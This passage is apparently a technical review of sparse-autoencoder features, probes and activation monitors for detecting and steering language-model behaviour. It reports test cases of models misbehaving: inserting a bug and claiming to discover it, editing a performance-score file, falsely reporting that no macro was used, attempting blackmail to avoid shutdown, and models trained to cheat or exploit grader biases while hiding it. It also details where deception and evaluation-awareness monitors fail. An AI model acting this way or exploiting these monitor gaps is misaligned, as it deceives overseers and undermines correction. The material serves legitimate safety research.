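The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with 500 concepts for each of the four layers. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it, and Gemma's answers to other instructions served as examples without it. Each method had 144 examples for training, half with the concept, and about 72 for testing detection. The test examples included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a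 savings bank.

Most of the methods represent a concept by a single direction, which they use both to detect the concept and to steer. They differ in how they find that direction:

- Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.
- A linear probe learns to classify tokens from the two sets of text.
- A supervised steering vector learns to make responses with the concept more likely.
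- ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for detection and steering together.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) does the same for the differences between pairs of activations.

The SAE method uses a feature's encoder direction for detection and its decoder direction for steering. One version uses the feature whose label supplied the concept, and the other uses the feature whose activations best separate the training examples.

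In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept while the method tried to bring the concept into the answers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a 0 on any measure gets 0. The team tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions, then tested the best one on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

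| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
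| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |

The top three methods do not differ significantly on detection, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. Of the nine methods with both scores, the linear probe ranks second at detection and eighth at steering. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.33. Difference in means detects about as well as the probe, but its steering score is more than twice as high, as expected if difference in means is closer to a pattern and the probe is a filter.

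The two SAE versions differ in a similar way. Choosing a feature by its activations instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly. The published labels were evidently a poor guide even to the text that activates the features.

These results support the second premise, because a direction that is nearly useless for changing the model's text can still be an excellent detector. They don't show that a good detector must be poor at changing the text, since ReFT-r1 does well at both. They also don't test the third premise directly, because the team did not sort the SAE features into input and output features.

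The benchmark's targets are also easy to find in the text. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits statistical quirks of generated text, and that the feature labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. AxBench therefore provides a lot of evidence about detecting topics but very little about detecting what a model intends.

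Rare targets were much harder to detect. The team added 3,600 examples without the concept, so that only about 1% of the test set contained it, and measured the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of targets that the detector catches. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the linear probe's F1 fell from 0.908 to 0.675, and that of the SAE feature chosen by label fell from 0.765 to 0.281.

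### SAE features and ordinary probes

Each AxBench SAE score comes from a single feature, so a monitor that combined several might do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The main results use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the last token of each text.

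The SAE probes were classifiers fitted to the activations of the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. The ordinary probes were five standard kinds of classifier fitted to the model's full activation vector.

They then tested what SAE probes would add for someone who already had the ordinary ones. For each task, they picked the probe that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first choosing only from the ordinary probes and then from both kinds. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

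The team had expected SAE probes to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels in a direct comparison with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these tests.

The SAE probes come close to following the third premise, because the team chose the features by what activated them. But an ordinary probe is also a direction that researchers choose for detection, and it detects at least as well. The premise is therefore no reason to prefer SAE features when labelled examples are available.

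SAE features have a clearer use when researchers don't know what they are looking for, because an ordinary probe can only detect what they have thought to label. In a 2025 exercise, teams investigated a model trained to conceal an objective. According to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25*, a later comparison of eight techniques found that analysing SAE features and analysing the training data were the most effective. Keyword searches helped only if the investigators already knew what to search for.

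### Signals that the model does not use

The second premise needs qualifying, because a signal that merely accompanies the target in the training data may not do so in new text. Suppose the deceptive answers in the training examples are longer than the honest ones. A probe could learn to detect length, doing very well on similar examples but missing short lies. Similarly, the classifier in Marks and colleagues' study partly learned gender instead of profession.

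Monitoring a feature that the model needs for a behaviour would catch every case of that behaviour, even on unfamiliar text. For example, if the model could not deceive anyone without a certain feature, every deception would have to activate it. The feature might also be active at other times, so monitoring it could still produce false alarms.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on text that differed from the training data, using eight tasks. In some, they changed the language of the text, and in others they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of the eight raised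 the AUROC on the new text by 0.024. Doing the same on a second task raised it by 0.052.

Irrelevant correlates therefore do some harm, but this is weak evidence that monitors should rely only on features the model uses. The team did not check whether the model used any of these features, and logistic regression, which can rely on correlates just as easily, handled the new text better. In practice, testing on varied data may matter more than showing that the model uses the signal. Any monitor that reads activations could also fail if the model starts to misbehave without producing the signal.

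### Detecting a topic and detecting an intention

The third premise can fail when the target is something about the model. A feature that fires on text about deception might fire when the model summarises a novel about a con artist, when a user admits to lying, when the model plays a dishonest character at the user's request, and when the model deceives the user. The feature detects the topic correctly in all four cases, but three of them would be false positives for a monitor that used it to detect deception by the model.

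Models seem to share features between these cases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant.

The same confusion affects monitors for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). As a control, they included 50 transcripts of people using the model for programming. The tool flagged two of them. In both, the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations, and nobody was testing the model.

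In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the calculator.

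Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined a similar case with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say. "Hiding" was on the list even before the calculator returned its wrong answer. They attribute this to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that treated "hiding" as a sign of deception would have raised an alarm over the wording of the instructions.

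Choosing features by the text that activates them can also make researchers miss a useful signal. One SAE feature in the same study fires most strongly on technical prose, such as passages on neutron capture and the Hubble constant. A researcher would probably label it "technical exposition" and never consider it for a safety monitor. But its top words under the Jacobian lens include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and it also fires on hoax science papers. In a test scenario, the model remarked that the situation was artificial in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 when the feature was suppressed. The feature seems to detect fabricated content, which its top output words indicated better than the text that most strongly activates it.

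### When the signal arrives

A monitor could instead use output features, which are closer to what the model does, but many of them fire just before the word they promote. If a feature for "Sorry" becomes active in the last few layers, the word appears almost immediately, and a monitor that reads the text would catch it with much less effort.

Features in the earliest layers are available sooner, but they mostly show which words are in the text rather than how the model interprets them.

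Some signals fall between input and output features because they appear before the reply but go beyond the text. In one experiment, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and then says that all the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that sentence, before the model has begun its answer, the Jacobian lens gives "safe" and "safely" for the smaller dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger one. For the version of the model before assistant training, the lens gives "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The safety-related readings look like an assessment by the assistant rather than a topic in the sentence or the next word.

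Some internal signals never reach the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then forced its answer to begin with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed "BUT". In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the forced option, so someone reading only the text would have seen no objection.

### Intermediate concepts in alignment audits

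The most informative signals in these audits were also intermediate ones. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens gives "leverage" and "scandal" while the model reads about the affair, "threat" and "survival" while it reads about the shutdown, and "leverage" and "threatening" just before it replies.

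In 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted to blackmail the executive. These words may show that it considered blackmail, or only that it understood what the emails made possible. A monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of imminent blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

The lens also gave "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for these and related words throughout the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The model was therefore using information in these directions, and its belief that the scenario was fake had been one reason for its good behaviour.

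Other cases come from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens gave "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

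In these two cases the researchers already knew what the model had done, which makes it easier to find fitting words among the lens's top tokens. Case studies also don't show how often the same words appear when a model is behaving well. Two experiments with control models are stronger evidence.

The first used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", these words were common in the cheating model and almost absent in the control. But the signal was already strong in an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised cheating through reinforcement learning. Some of the signal may therefore come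 from the subject of those documents rather than from a disposition to cheat.

The second used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade its answers, and to hide this. Even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens's top 25 words at the start of the reply included "reward" or "bias". Neither word appeared for the control model, and the ordinary logit lens did not show either word for the trained model.

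In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also tried a simple monitor for evaluation awareness, which scores how highly the lens ranks "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests, as expected if the score tracks awareness. But only 10 of 16 sets of evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. They warn that "fictional" might also appear when someone is discussing novels, and suggest having a language model filter out such cases. They also found that "fictional" often ranks highly when the model plays a character, so role-play would cause similar false alarms.

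Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens. Their J++ lens divides the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce noisy readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

### Monitors in current use

Companies have a growing reason to read activations because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

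Anthropic now runs monitors in production that work by translating activations into text. This approach is attractive because a description can express more than a single score. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, because ordinary probes return only a number or a single token. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

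The natural language autoencoder that found the evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 shows where the difficulty lies. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The trained versions recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

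This objective does not require the description to be true, so a false statement can survive training if it helps the second model rebuild the vector or does little harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements about the text the model was reading. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were also more likely to be true. The team could check these statements against the text, but it cannot do the same for a statement about what the model believes.

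False alarms also build up over a long conversation. In the evaluation-awareness tests, the team took descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them showed awareness. If one description in a thousand falsely showed awareness, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts without evaluation awareness would be flagged. Requiring the same theme at several tokens would reduce this, but would also miss signals that appear only briefly.

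These descriptions can still reveal things that other methods miss. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros, but the model used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its text.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compared this tool with the Jacobian lens by giving each to an AI agent that judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The two agents performed about equally on four transcripts. On a transcript in which the model gave an even number because its instructions rewarded even numbers, the agent with the descriptions scored 10 out of 10 and the agent with the lens scored 4.5. The lens had shown "reward", but not whether the model thought it had achieved a hidden goal. The comparison is biased towards the descriptions,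 because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them.

Both tools read mainly from the middle or later part of the model. The autoencoders use a layer about two-thirds of the way through, well past the early layers where Arad and colleagues found most input features. An ordinary probe is still a sensible first choice for detecting requests for malware, because the target is in the text. A monitor for deception needs a harder test than monitors for either kind of target have usually received. The test's negative examples should include novels about liars, dishonest characters in role-play and users who admit to lying, so that the monitor cannot pass by recognising the topic.

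## Whether control should rely on output features

Steering uses only a feature's decoder direction, so the encoder direction doesn't affect the result. Someone who wants a model to write about hair should therefore choose a feature that measurably leads to text about hair, whether or not it activates on such text. Researchers have usually looked instead for a feature whose activating text matches the concept they want.

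This argument supports choosing features by their measured effect, but it doesn't show that the best choices will be output features in the narrow sense of late-layer features that promote a few related tokens. The evidence for measuring effects is much stronger than the evidence for preferring such features.

### Steering with and without a filter

Arad and colleagues tested whether their output score predicts how well a feature steers. For each feature, the model continued 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens, at 12 steering strengths. If $S$ is the set of continuations and $\ell$ the feature's logit lens list of 20 tokens, the measure of success is the average number of listed tokens per continuation:

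$$G = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\{t \in s : t \in \ell\}|$$

Each feature's strength was chosen to maximize the ratio of success to perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text.

Without any filter, average success was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two sizes of Gemma 2. Dropping the roughly 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping the same number of features at random made no real difference. The filter did more than select features from late layers, since it also raised average success among late-layer features alone, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

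Some of this gain arises because the output score and the success measure overlap. The output score is essentially the probability that a strong push makes a listed token the next word, and the success measure counts tokens from the same list over the next 20 words. The prompt used to compute the output score, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 openings. Still, the experiment shows that one strong push on one prompt predicts the effect of weaker pushes on many others. This is useful because an output score takes only about six seconds to compute, or 27 hours for a whole SAE with 16,400 features.

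Counting tokens also rewards repetition. A continuation of "hair" repeated 20 times would score 20, and its perplexity would be fairly low because repeated text is easy to predict. The team therefore discarded any strength at which average success exceeded 3. This removes the worst cases, but the text they give as the best result for the "activism" feature still contains "movement" four times in one sentence. A fluent passage about braids and barbers, however, would score 0 unless those words were on the list.

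### The AxBench rerun

AxBench largely avoids these problems because a judge model rates each answer on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency. SAE features had steered poorly on AxBench, so Arad and colleagues applied their filter and repeated the test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The table gives scores out of 2, and its last four rows are AxBench's published results. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

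| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered scores are about three times AxBench's published SAE scores, but only 86% higher than the team's own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench's scores was present without the filter.

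Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions, or because judge models are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean.

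The second order never gives a lower score and can give a much higher one. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Another follows the instruction but omits the concept, for ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and so an overall score of

$$\frac{3}{1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2} = 1.2$$

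even though neither answer did what the researcher wanted. The SAE scores from the rerun are therefore not on the same scale as the published scores of the other methods. The claim that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is unsafe for this reason.

Filtering also changed which concepts were averaged. AxBench assigns one SAE feature to each concept, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. If two concepts score 0.8 and 0.2, dropping the second raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8 without improving control over either. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained, and they did not score the other methods on the same subset.

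The output score thus helps predict which SAE features will steer well, but the rerun doesn't show that using the score gives control over more concepts. If a concept's feature fails the filter, a researcher would have to find another feature for that concept, and there may not be one.

### Choosing by the size of the effect

The output score depends on the logit lens list, so it can miss a feature whose effect the list describes badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a measure that needs no list. They amplify a feature and record how much the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest next tokens change, using

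$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. They call $C_k$ token confidence and select the features that change it most in either direction. The table shows average AxBench scores for their SAEs.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
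| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

On these averages, the new measure is 41%, 37% and 13% ahead of the output score, less than the 52.52% in the paper's abstract. Part of the lead may come from how the team selected features. They divided features into tiers by the size of the change, measured how well each tier steered, and kept the best tier for each SAE. Choosing the tier after seeing the steering scores favours the new measure.

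Token confidence is a crude measure of control because it ignores which tokens are likely. If a push replaces a 90% chance of "the" with a 90% chance of "hair" and leaves the other probabilities alone, $C_k$ doesn't change. Wang and colleagues also read a lower value as greater confidence, but it often means less. For $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. This mistake doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change. The measure works well despite being so crude, which suggests that many SAE features barely affect the output and that much of the benefit of any filter comes from removing them.

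The same study compared interpretability scores with steering performance across 90 SAEs. A judge model described each feature from text that activated it, then predicted which new passages would activate it, so the interpretability score reflects only a feature's inputs. SAEs with higher scores tended to steer better, but the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was only 0.298, meaning that about 65% of pairs of SAEs ranked in the same order on both measures. The comparison used averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within an SAE steer best.

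### Features chosen by what activates them

Some features chosen for the inputs they detect do steer well. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched each tag to the features that fired most often in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They then dropped features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

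The features from several forums, each with a separately tuned strength, steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score, performance fell only modestly. So features selected entirely by what activated them also had the effects their labels suggested.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, but the two studies measured inputs differently. The input score is based on the single token on which a feature fires hardest, so it picks out features such as the one for "primary". A feature that fires throughout a post about baseball tracks a topic, and amplifying a topic is closer to what people mean by steering. The layers also matter, since Jørgensen and Hansen used only layers 17 and 32 of 42, and most token detectors are in the early layers.

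Their result also applies to an easier set of concepts than AxBench's, since they kept only tags with at least 50 posts and the clearest matches. Prompting scored higher on these labels too. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. Choosing features by their inputs can therefore work for common topics with well-matched features, but nobody has shown that it works in general.

Labels and effects differ more sharply for formatting features. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for features that were among the most active at the end of a prompt only when the prompt included a certain instruction. For the instruction to write in lowercase, the search found two features in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with public labels about things like audio and punctuation. Steering with either feature produced lowercase answers 91 to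 92% of the time without the instruction, compared with 80% for the written instruction without steering.

For JSON, a data format, the same procedure of comparing activations found three features with fitting labels, but only steering showed which ones worked. The three gave valid answers 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, while adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1%. In both tasks, adding the average difference between activations with and without the instruction worked better than any single feature, at 95.6% for lowercase and 97.6% for JSON.

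A behaviour may also be spread over several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that compare activations on good and bad outputs, then steer with the 100 or more features that differ most. Using more features helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off or reversed. When they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 50th to 150th, some of the 32 random sets did better than the original top 100. A few would probably have done so by luck, so this shows only that the ranking is imperfect.

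Their remedy adds features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, in case the SAE has split one concept across several features. This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, method and task, but the median gain was about 1.2 percentage points and only five gains exceeded two points. The researchers did not compare this remedy with choosing features by their effects.

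### Side effects and changing contexts

Steering with a feature can have the intended effect and also cause side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify features that do this before steering with them. The method uses the same linear approximation as attribution, but applies it to the activations of later features instead of the logits. A feature whose decoder direction overlaps with many directions that later features respond to should therefore have many side effects. Its overlap with other decoder directions, its effect on the logits and the features that tend to be active with it might all help predict these side effects.

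Duan measured the effects of 300 features in each of four models. Stability is the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its average effect. Side effects are the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. Duan then trained a regression on some of the features to predict which of the others would steer cleanly. The table compares the features predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy, on new text.

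| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Side effects, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions worked on both measures only in GPT-2. In Pythia they identified more stable features, and in Llama they identified features with about a quarter fewer side effects. In Gemma, the difference in side effects was statistically significant but very small. The most useful predictor also changed from model to model. A researcher would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features in each new model before predicting the rest, which would still save some work.

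A more basic objection is that a feature may not have a single effect to measure. The stability scores show that, in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, a feature's effect in a given context had little in common with its average effect. This fits the diffuse effects that Hoang and colleagues found in Gemma, and it suggests that an output score from one neutral prompt may not hold in other contexts.

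The cosine may exaggerate the problem, though, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature always raises the logit for "hair" by 2, while each of Gemma's other 256,000 logits moves at random by about 0.01. Together, the small changes form a vector of length about 5, so stability would be only 0.37, even though the effect on "hair" is reliable. Duan also used a small push at a single token. A test on many prompts can answer the narrower question of whether a feature steers reliably towards one concept.

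Context also changes during a single answer. Xie found that constant steering often made the model repeat one word, such as "Since", when solving mathematical problems. Reducing the strength after each generated token helped. At step $t$, the strength was

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting strength, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast it falls. A strong early push started the model on a step-by-step solution, and the model then continued largely on its own. A feature that seems to steer badly may simply be active for too long.

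### Good detectors that do not steer

Probes offer the clearest case against choosing a steering direction by how well it detects. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes to read the correct answers to tasks from the activations of six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes already had AUROCs of at least 0.99, while the largest model's own answers were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.524. Its answers reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

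Xun then steered along each probe's weight vector, and along random directions of the same length, and measured the change in the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe direction's effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. In four combinations from early in training, it made the answer worse. It improved the answer only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that improvement was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would pass the threshold by chance, so the one improvement is weak evidence of a real effect.

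The title describes representations that "become readable before they become causal", but none of the six models responded to the push at the last checkpoint. The information had still become much more prominent during training. In the largest model, activations varied 57 times as much along the probe direction at the end as at step 1,000.

These results are strong evidence against using a probe for control. They are weaker evidence that the models don't use the information, because a probe's weights are a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, and adding a filter also changes whatever it was built to cancel. Adding the average difference between the two classes would have been a fairer test, but Xun did not try it. The measurements were also coarse. No effect exceeded 0.016 logits, which is less than a random push typically produced in the two largest models. However, larger pushes didn't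 help, and two sizes of another model, OLMo 2, showed the same pattern more weakly.

Steering with probe directions sometimes works. Liu, Wang and Zou used them as a baseline on a task about conflicting knowledge. The directions raised the success rate of Llama 2 7B from 38% to 65%, but that of Gemma 2 2B only from 41% to 42%. A researcher can't tell from a probe's accuracy how well its direction will steer.

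### Changing words and changing decisions

Most steering tests measure the subject or format of a text, but people concerned with safety usually want to change what a model decides to do. Suppose a coding model has decided to insert a bug and then claim to have discovered it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in one test. A feature in the last layers that makes the word "honest" more likely might only lead the model to describe its report as honest.

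AxBench can't distinguish these kinds of change. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asks how to say "good evening" in French while an "alcohol" feature is active. The model correctly answers "Bonsoir", then adds a warning about excessive drinking. In another, a user asks for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school while a "dinosaur" feature is active. The model proposes names for a channel about dinosaurs. Only the dinosaur feature changed how the model interpreted its task, but the judge gave both answers 1.5 out of 2.

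Changing a model's wording can change its decision, because each new word depends on the words already written. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will probably become a refusal. When Gurnee and colleagues (2026) forced Claude's answer to begin with an option it had not preferred, Claude usually went on to argue for that option. Changing the wording is less promising when an agent's harmful step is an action, such as editing a file, that it takes before describing it.

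Intervening at an earlier layer gives later layers a chance to adapt the rest of the computation. AxBench offers some support for this, since two steering methods scored higher in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, about halfway through the model, than at layer 31, about three-quarters of the way through. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31, and difference in means scored 0.322 and 0.158. The two layers were tested on different concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both sets, so they seem equally difficult.

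Layer 20 also scores higher than layer 31 in AxBench's published SAE results, by 0.191 to 0.140. In Arad and colleagues' rerun, SAE features scored higher at layer 31 without a filter, by 0.387 to 0.293, but higher at layer 20 with the strictest filter, by 0.546 to 0.470. One explanation is that the middle layer has more features with no useful effect, but its effective features are better for steering because more layers follow them. This is uncertain because layer 20 is ahead in only one of the two sets of unfiltered scores, and the number of concepts left after filtering is unknown. The "primary" feature never steered usefully, which shows that being upstream is not enough to make a feature useful for steering.

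The clearest case of a changed decision also came from the middle of a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) removed directions there, such as the one for "fake", and Claude then attempted blackmail in some runs. For controlling decisions, a shared concept with a measured effect on behaviour looks like a better target than a late feature that promotes particular words.

### One direction to detect and another to act

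If detection and control call for different directions, a system could use one to decide when to intervene and another to intervene. For example, it could apply a vector that causes refusal only when it detects a harmful request. If that vector were always on, the model would refuse harmless requests too.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such a system. It has a condition vector $c$, which detects a type of prompt, and a behaviour vector $v$, which induces refusal:

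$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$, so its cosine with $h$ equals the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. A search over the training data sets the threshold $\theta$, the layer to check, and whether the system acts above or below the threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the system checks layer 7 of 32. Once the condition holds, the system adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the answer.

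The condition vector reflects what the model reads and the behaviour vector what it writes, because the team computed them from different parts of the text. For the condition vector, they compared activations over whole prompts, using 4,050 harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones. For the behaviour vector, they attached the openings of refusals and of helpful answers to the same instructions, then compared activations only on those openings.

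The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused before and after conditional steering, on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful, before / after | Harmless, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 2.4 |

Adding the behaviour vector without the condition raised refusals on both kinds of prompt in all seven models the team tested, so the selectivity came from the condition vector. The team could also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests for either hate speech or legal opinions, or reverse one, for example to refuse everything except health questions. Reversed conditions worked better for subjects that were clearly distinct from the rest. For example, models restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than models restricted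 to legal opinions.

This is good evidence that using one vector to detect and another to steer works, at least when what must be detected is in the prompt and the desired behaviour is a refusal. It doesn't show that separate vectors are necessary, because the team did not try one vector in both roles or swap the two. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, so a detector of unpleasant subjects could have done well without recognising harmful intent. Either step can also fail. If the detection step catches 90% of harmful prompts and steering makes the model refuse 95% of those, a model that otherwise refuses nothing will refuse only 85.5% of harmful prompts.

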